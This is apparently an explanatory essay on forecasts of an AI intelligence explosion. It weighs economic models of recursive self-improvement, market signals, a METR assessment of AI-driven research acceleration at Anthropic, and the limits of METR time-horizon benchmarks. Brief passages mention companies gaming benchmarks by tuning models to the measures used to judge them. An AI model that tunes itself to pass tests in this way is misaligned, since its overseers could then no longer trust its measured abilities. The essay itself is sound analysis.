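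His main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and left everything else alone, which didn't work well. The benefits came once they put electric power wherever they wanted it and arranged the factory around the assembly line. This change took 40 years, because it also required new ways of training, hiring and firing workers, and new labor laws.

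On this view, no laboratory milestone can suddenly put everyone out of work. If a developer announced a TED-AI tomorrow, hospitals and courts would still have to decide what to let it do and who would be responsible for its mistakes.

The electricity analogy has a weakness here because a TED-AI, unlike an electric motor, could plan the new organization and train people to work in it. That would cut some of the 40 years, although voters and regulators would still need time to agree to the changes.

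The argument is also little help in predicting how soon someone will build superintelligence. An intelligence explosion needs only one company to reorganize its work around AI, and AI companies are unusually keen to do that. Narayanan acknowledges that his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

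### Evidence against "normal technology"

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) tells readers in its contents list that if disappointment with GPT-5 has nudged them toward the thesis, they may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, one brilliant model would not refute the thesis.

They would accept the kind of discontinuity Narayanan described as evidence against their view, if it were visible in AI's effects on the world. A clear case would be AI agents taking over a large occupation within two or three years, with no reorganization around them. But Narayanan sets no threshold, and he lists self-improvement as an exception in advance, so an intelligence explosion could fall outside his framework rather than refute it. Some of the pair's other claims are easier to test. In August they reported, on early evidence from two case studies, that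 AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. An agent that could do it would be a sign that the self-improvement exception was close.

### Slow effects on the economy

In a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. After 20 years, the economy would be about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Most governments would welcome that gain, but it is tiny compared with what one might expect from "a country of geniuses in a data center". Cowen also expects radical changes in people's jobs and status, but not mass unemployment.

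In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that some large employers were adding staff again, partly because of AI's costs and limitations. This hiring is good evidence against Sam Altman's remark in July that the singularity had more or less arrived, but weak evidence about 2030, because employers hire for the AI they have now.

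### What markets imply

Cowen also has a challenge for people who expect AI to end in disaster, which is to ask why they don't short the market, or bet on prices falling. A similar argument applies to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. People who think they will be much richer in a few years have less reason to save today, and so do people who think they will be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, so interest rates should rise well before superintelligence arrives. In a simple textbook model,

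*r* = *ρ* + *g*,

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience and *g* is the growth of consumption. If impatience is 1%, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and Cowen's 2.5% gives 3.5%. Growth of 20% would give a rate of 21%, and long-term rates are nowhere near that.

Most investors would be unsure, however, and uncertainty changes the result a great deal. Suppose that growth stays at 2% for three years and then jumps to 20% if superintelligence arrives. The same model gives these rates for a ten-year loan made today:

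| Chance of the jump | Ten-year rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 7.4% |
| Certain | 15.6% |

A 20% chance of much faster growth raises interest rates by far less than a fifth of the full effect, because fixed payments are worth most if growth stays ordinary. Interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's view than against Erdil's. Rates should be several percentage points higher if investors shared Kokotajlo's view, but only about a point and a half higher if they shared Erdil's, and other influences such as heavy government borrowing could easily mask a difference that small.

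Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and fears that AI will end in catastrophe, discussed Cowen's challenge with the writer Robert Wright in October. According to the outline of the episode, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira conceded that Cowen "has" him on interest rates. On share prices, he defended his position with a valuation that allows for doom and is still 20 times a company's annual profits, which is not an unusual price.

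A common formula for a company's ratio of price to profits is 1/(*d* + *h* − *g*), where *d* is the discount rate, *h* is the yearly chance that everything ends and *g* is the growth rate of profits. An ordinary company with a 7% discount rate, 2% growth and no risk of everything ending is worth 1/0.05, or 20 times its profits. A company with a 5% discount rate, 10% growth and a 10% yearly risk of everything ending is also worth 20 times its profits, so investors can't distinguish the two cases from share prices alone.

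Shares in AI companies are more informative, because they should be worth vastly more if superintelligence is near and its owners keep the profits. Anthropic aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). If Anthropic captured a tenth of Erdil's $20 trillion in remote wages, kept a quarter of that as profit, and were valued at 20 times its profits, it would be worth $10 trillion. On those assumptions, a $1.4 trillion valuation is consistent with at most a 14% chance of such an outcome, and less if investors also value Anthropic's existing business. But investors may expect superintelligence soon and still think competitors or governments will take most of the gains.

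The evidence people trust often depends on what they already think. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Richard Hanania observes that those who see AI as a normal technology look at markets, while those who expect utopia or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. Hanania himself sees AI as a normal technology. One of his critics replied that capability measures have grown exponentially and point to very short timelines.

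Market prices may be wrong. In 2000, investors badly overestimated how fast the internet would grow, and they could be underestimating AI now. Traders who spot such an error can normally profit by correcting it, but here they have little reason to try. Someone who bets on higher interest rates may wait years for the payoff, and the winnings will be worth little if superintelligence brings either catastrophe or great abundance. The few people who expect superintelligence soon also can't move the price of government debt on their own. Investors also know less than the AI companies do. They saw only the redacted version of METR's report, which came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

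## Whether AI can speed up its own development enough

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree most about what would happen at a company where AI did all the research but the stock of chips stopped growing. In the simplest model of this situation, a single number determines whether progress accelerates or slows down.

### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose a company finds a way to run its AI on half the computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. If people do the company's research, this saves money but doesn't make the research much faster, whereas if AI does all of it, the research staff doubles.

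Improvements also get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Economists describe this with a number, *r*. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but a staff twice as large does the work. The time needed changes by a factor of

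2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is exactly 1, the larger staff and the harder work cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 1.25, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much work as the last but takes only 0.87 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long. When the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
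|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.1 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 12 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Tenth | 28.5 | 6 | 1.7 |
| All ten together | 148 | 60 | 35 |

Ten doublings make the AI about 1,000 times as efficient. That takes a little under three years in the fast case and more than twelve in the slow one. If *r* stayed at 1.25 forever, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 46 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

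The model assumes that AI does every part of the research. If people still had to choose the experiments, they would soon hold up the growing number of AIs doing the rest. It also assumes that efficiency gains immediately produce more research, but some only help once the company has trained a new AI model. Most importantly, it assumes that twice as many copies of an AI do twice as much research, although real researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same results.

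Economists allow for this with an exponent, λ, so that *n* times as many researchers do only *n*^λ times as much work. A second exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, uses a λ of 0.4, so doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 32%. The loop still accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, but more gently. With that λ and an *r* of 1.25, each doubling takes 0.95 times as long as the last, and all ten take about four years.

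### Estimates of r

Nobody has run an AI company without human researchers, so estimates of *r* rely on historical data. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for long enough, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Erdil himself worked on one of the best-known estimates. According to *GATE*, he and his colleagues found in 2024 that software had returns of around 1.25 in several fields, including computer vision and computer chess. Taken literally, that is enough for an intelligence explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats the same work as inconclusive but advises preparing for the possibility that software alone could keep accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also argues that once AI automates AI research,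 the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

A newer estimate is closer to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the computing power needed to run a model, whereas earlier studies used the power needed to train one. It combines four estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 annually. For research effort it uses 0.86 a year, based on the growth of AI companies' staff. The ratio is

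0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07,

at which each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the last.

The result depends heavily on which estimates go into the average. One of the four measures the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. It is the only one that measures running costs directly. It gives a growth rate of 1.17, which would raise *r* to 1.36 if used alone. The paper averages it with three estimates based on training because it comes from a small number of openly available models over a short period.

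An estimate could use either the cost of running AI or the cost of training it, and choosing between them is difficult. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that lower running costs translate most directly into more AI systems doing research, while it is unclear how many extra researchers a cheaper training run is worth. A good estimate would include both costs, but nobody has worked out how to weigh them.

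Computing power is an even bigger problem. Companies' experiments grew along with their staff, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. If research effort grew by 1.2 a year once computing power is included, *r* would be 0.92/1.2, or 0.77, and the loop would slow down. But AI researchers might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, or to run experiments with less computing power, which would raise *r*.

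Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The second version supports Erdil's worry about chips, but the data don't show which version is right.

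An estimate of *r* near 1 that could be seriously wrong in either direction makes it hard to justify confident predictions that there will or won't be an explosion.

### The loop while people still do much of the work

The value of *r* matters most once AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. This condition also applies before AI does all the research.

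Three quantities matter, each giving the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

- *a* is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate at which researchers find further improvements.
- *b* is the effect of AI's capabilities on that rate.
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI's capabilities.

The acceleration sustains itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

In an invented example with *a* at 0.4, *b* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.5, the total is 0.8, so an initial burst of progress fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 1.3, the total is 1.05 and the same company's progress accelerates. Full automation could raise *b* a lot, but it wouldn't guarantee a total above 1, so I. J. Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong.

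The value of *b* is the most uncertain, as two of the economists wrote in METR (2026)'s research notes. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly using Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came out, the actual gain has been about 9% a point. At that rate, productivity doubles every eight points instead of the five needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

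By this measure, the loop was therefore about 60% as strong as it needed to be, and it seemed to be getting stronger. But the 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people often misjudge. The economists called their calculation very loose and a first draft. They thought several things could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data and of chips for experiments, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

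### METR's report on Anthropic

Two months later, on 5 November, METR published much better evidence about one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the economics paper, wrote it with his colleagues Rush, Whitfill and Wijk.

They had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, and records of how much Anthropic was spending to run its AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with the two METR considered best informed about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few details it considered too sensitive.

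The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

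Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz notes that an observer who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump in ability, followed by progress at the old rate.

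METR then considered all its evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range is wider than the confidence interval for the index, which covers only the statistical uncertainty in one measure.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but no faster than before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers. AI working entirely on its own had contributed little so far, but METR saw signs that it would soon do more.

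METR's finding on bottlenecks matters most for the forecasts. It saw no evidence that a lack of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, so it saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its assessment. A year without a bottleneck would also be little evidence for the longer run of progress that Erdil doubts.

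### From a doubling to 1.7

The AI Futures Project based its November forecasts on an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7. METR's figures lead to that number by more than one route. If AI and the other causes each add something to the pace, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Splitting a doubling logarithmically, which assumes that the causes' effects multiply, also gives about 1.7. The similar figure in the Haiku document is a coincidence, because it measures the acceleration from all causes.

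The method therefore matters much less than METR's two estimates. The table uses the logarithmic split. Its 50% column uses a share close to the lowest consistent with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration.

| Anthropic's pace compared with before | AI's part, if it caused 50% | AI's part, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 |

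If the value at the bottom right is correct, AI is already more than doubling the pace of research, and even Lifland and colleagues' dates might be too late. Their 1.7 is a sensible middle value, but a forecast that uses it as a fixed value leaves out much of the uncertainty.

A speedup of 1.7 also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic achieved it while adding staff and chips, and the economists' condition is about what would happen without those additions. Dean Ball of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its own successor. Ball thinks METR found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion, because people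 probably still specify most of the "well-specified tasks".

Weak recursion can still be very fast, and Ball expects it could produce faster progress over the next year than any so far. It could also gradually become strong recursion as people specify less of the work.

### How reliable the doubling is

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the full report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that material was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. The redactions also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Its researchers disagreed about some of the evidence.

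METR has some independence because it runs on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Readers still have to trust its judgment more than they should. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should want to see the full report.

The AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. If AI improves faster at these than at other work, the index overstates how much the models have improved overall. This may matter less for the feedback loop, because a lot of AI research also produces results that a computer can check.

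The choice of comparison period could also make the speedup look larger than it is. METR noted that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year but gained only 8 a year in the comparison period. If it now gains 15.2, its progress is 1.9 times as fast as in that period but only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

New techniques can also speed up progress without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists other people's explanations for the doubling at Anthropic, including a one-time jump, a company tuning its models to its own measures, and a shift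 of training compute toward reinforcement learning.

Average growth can accelerate without any component speeding up, if the faster-growing components become a larger share of the total. Todd gives an example from AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, without either company's growth rate having to increase. Moving resources from a slowly improving training method to a quickly improving one would have the same effect, but the acceleration would end once the move was complete.

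Data from more models would help test these explanations. If there was a one-time jump, the index should return to its old rate of growth from a higher level. If AI is driving the acceleration, growth should stay fast or get faster as the models improve. It is too early to be sure, because the models METR examined finished training only a few months apart. But METR's interviews, and its view that AI's contribution has grown over time, make a pure one-time jump less likely.

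### How productive Anthropic's staff are

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than METR measured. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to say what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

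The amount of code that Anthropic produces is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's projects as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate the effect on researchers' output (Kwa 2026). Output rises by less than eightfold because writing code is only part of a researcher's job, but every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled it. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, which may overstate AI's effect. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

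The lower, more believable estimates of how much AI has raised staff productivity support the case for an explosion better than the figure of 12 does, because they leave more room for future acceleration. If AI had made the staff 12 times as productive but the company only 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of productivity would have added only about 16% to the pace of progress. Something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would be holding the company back badly. If AI had only doubled productivity and the company were still 1.7 times as fast, that one doubling would have added 70%. The comparison is rough, because progress on the index takes a while to reflect current work.

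### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on increasingly capable models, replied the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

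He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is reasonable if the speedup is real, but in that case the public also has more need to check the evidence and less ability to do so.

McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood under its safety policy. Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon reach the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had probably crossed that threshold already.

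### Naam's case against an explosion

In his September essay, also published as *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but argues that this feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. He calculates from the available data that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

A simple version of the argument shows how much this would matter. Suppose a loop is a fifth as strong as it needs to be. One unit of progress then brings about another 0.2 units, which bring about 0.04, and so on:

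1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

All the feedback adds only a quarter to the original progress. If the loop were 60% as strong as it must be to run away, as in the economists' rough calculation, total progress would be 2.5 times the original. This arithmetic simplifies both analyses, which don't measure the loop in exactly the same way, but the gap between them is large. Naam thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. On the economists' figures, AI might only have to keep becoming more useful in research for a while.

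Naam supports his view with OpenAI's data on its research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He also cites Anthropic's figures, which show that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completed none entirely by itself. He concludes that fully autonomous research, which might require an AI to work reliably for weeks or months, isn't close.

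METR's report weakens this case in two ways. First, it counts against Naam's argument, as summarized by Noahpinion, that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Epoch AI's April findings had already counted against that argument, but METR's do so more strongly. Second, the report describes a large speedup from AI that was mostly assisting people, so AI can accelerate research a lot before it can work alone. But a loop that still needs skilled people at every step is limited by the supply of those people, and Naam's data on autonomy are still good evidence that this limit applies today. Naam also acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

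In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* extended the argument to large teams of AI agents. In the experiments he reviewed, adding agents helped a team solve many problems faster but soon did little to help it solve harder ones. The parameter λ describes this problem, and with a λ of 0.4, a million copies would do about 250 times as much research as one. Naam thinks the real gain on hard problems would be far smaller.

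OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, is an awkward example for Naam, because many people credit it to a large team of agents. But it is only one example, and the same team might do less well at AI research, where agents also have to wait for experiments. Naam would like more data than the few experiments so far provide.

### Progress that gets faster and more expensive

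The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated. But they argue, according to Noahpinion's summary, that research spending has grown so much that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. If so, much of the acceleration comes from higher spending. Garicano and Imas also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

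This analysis and METR's mostly measure different things, although they seem to contradict each other. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, while Garicano and Imas looked at research spending, which also pays for staff, experiments and the computing power that runs AI agents. Ball makes the same point about Anthropic, saying that every leading company has enormously increased its use of computing power to run AI since METR's comparison period. When a company pays for chips so that AI can write code and analyze experiments, both the AI and the spending can be causes of the speedup.

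*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, as long as enough people work in parallel and share what they learn. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the more demanding case in which each AI system helps build a successor that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources.

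In the simple model, however, an explosion can happen even if each improvement takes more research than the last. When *r* is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before, but it still arrives sooner because there are twice as many AI researchers. Garicano and Imas's finding that costs are rising therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. They would have to show that the research needed more than doubles each time, and that it would continue to do so when the extra researchers came from efficiency gains.

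A forecast of superintelligence also depends on how many doublings the company needs. Suppose AI takes over all the research and the first doubling takes six months, compared with the nine or so implied by recent growth in efficiency. With *r* at 1.07, four doublings take about 22 months. With *r* at 0.93, they take about 26, even though the loop is already slowing down. Nobody yet knows how many doublings a SAR needs to become an ASI. If it needs only a few, Kokotajlo could be right about the date even if the loop eventually fizzles out. If it needs ten or more, the value of *r* could change the date by many years.

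## Whether test results predict performance in real work

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but much of people's work isn't well specified. If test scores are a good guide to what AI can do in an office or a laboratory, forecasts that superintelligence will arrive early are fairly natural extrapolations. Ramez Naam thinks the scores are a bad guide. In November 2026 he compared METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, with records of AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. He concluded that extrapolations from the tests were too optimistic by a factor of more than 30.

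### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The AI itself usually takes much less time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced time horizons to measure AI's abilities on a human scale, and forecasters soon adopted them. The AI Futures Project, whose model extends METR's trend, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

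METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, with the same instructions the AI will get. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

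Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^*k* has to equal a quarter, which requires a much shorter task if *k* is small.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a very shallow curve. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two values imply a *k* of about 0.58, so halving the length of a task raises the chance of success only from 50% to 60%. The last three rows below extend the same curve to success rates that METR doesn't report:

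| Success rate | Length of task for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The bottom row is too unreliable to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

In early 2025 the best 50% horizon was about 50 minutes, and Ziegler and colleagues found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had the best 50% horizon, about 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was 4 hours. The doubling time is now about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

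### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The best models now succeed at some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so the results give little evidence of the limits of their ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

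The same problem had affected weaker models. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the models of late 2025, so one or two lucky successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A company could also train its model on cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises like those in the collection. In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

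Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for it. METR nonetheless added much longer tasks in November, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

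Forecasters can avoid the shortage of long tasks by estimating horizons from a capabilities index. As a rule of thumb, five more points on Epoch AI's index (ECI) go with a doubling of the 80% horizon. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, as iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported. That implies a doubling every

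12 × 5 / 16.4 ≈ 3.7 months,

which is close to METR's four. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in the same way and estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These are extrapolations, since nobody has watched the models do a large sample of such tasks.

### Marcus's objection to the 50% threshold

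The Mythos result caused some panic on social media. Marcus responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar. He thinks unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI, and that a graph based on succeeding only half the time doesn't address it. He also noted that the graph covers only software tasks, and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years.

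Errors add up quickly over a long project. If an AI has to get ten steps right and succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes the whole project about 11% of the time (0.8^10), unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. At 50% a step, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

A 50% success rate can still be very useful if the work is easy to check, because a programmer can run the AI several times and keep whatever works. But repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. On tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 will therefore solve at most about two thirds of those tasks, however often a programmer reruns it. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would be enough to solve 97% of them.

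Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of what an AI can do unsupervised. His objection is weaker against the trend, because METR finds very similar growth at 50% and 80% success rates. He also doubts that the growth will last, and compares people who extend the graph to parents who expect a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doing so until college. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it acknowledges that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data so far can't show where growth might level off.

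### AI's record inside OpenAI and Google

Google and OpenAI have published figures on how often AI completes the work their own researchers give it. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these figures to calculate each company's 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The results were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from the capabilities index were roughly 6 hours and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

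Naam calculated the 16-minute figure himself after adjusting OpenAI's success rates upward, because researchers sometimes give an AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and the AI's tools sometimes fail. His result looks plausible. OpenAI found that in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. If the typical tasks in those ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two points, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since this calculation doesn't adjust for impossible tasks.

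*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, also supports a cautious reading. It concludes that AI is automating some parts of Google's AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated that research from end to end.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its testers are competent but new to each task, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a task that takes METR's testers nine hours might take an OpenAI researcher less than one, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Naam accepts that this explains as much as a factor of ten and notes that the *AI 2027* team had allowed for such a difference.

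METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, whereas real assignments depend on earlier conversations, other people and goals that change. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recounts that METR's researchers rated their tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that AI's results dropped substantially when people judged the whole product and not just whether it passed automatic tests.

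This helps to answer a question Epoch AI raised when the best horizons were about an hour. It asked why billions of people were still writing emails, since most emails take less than an hour to write. Some people may not have been using AI much, but a one-hour horizon on tidy software tasks also did not mean that AI could do every one-hour task.

### Whether the gap is growing

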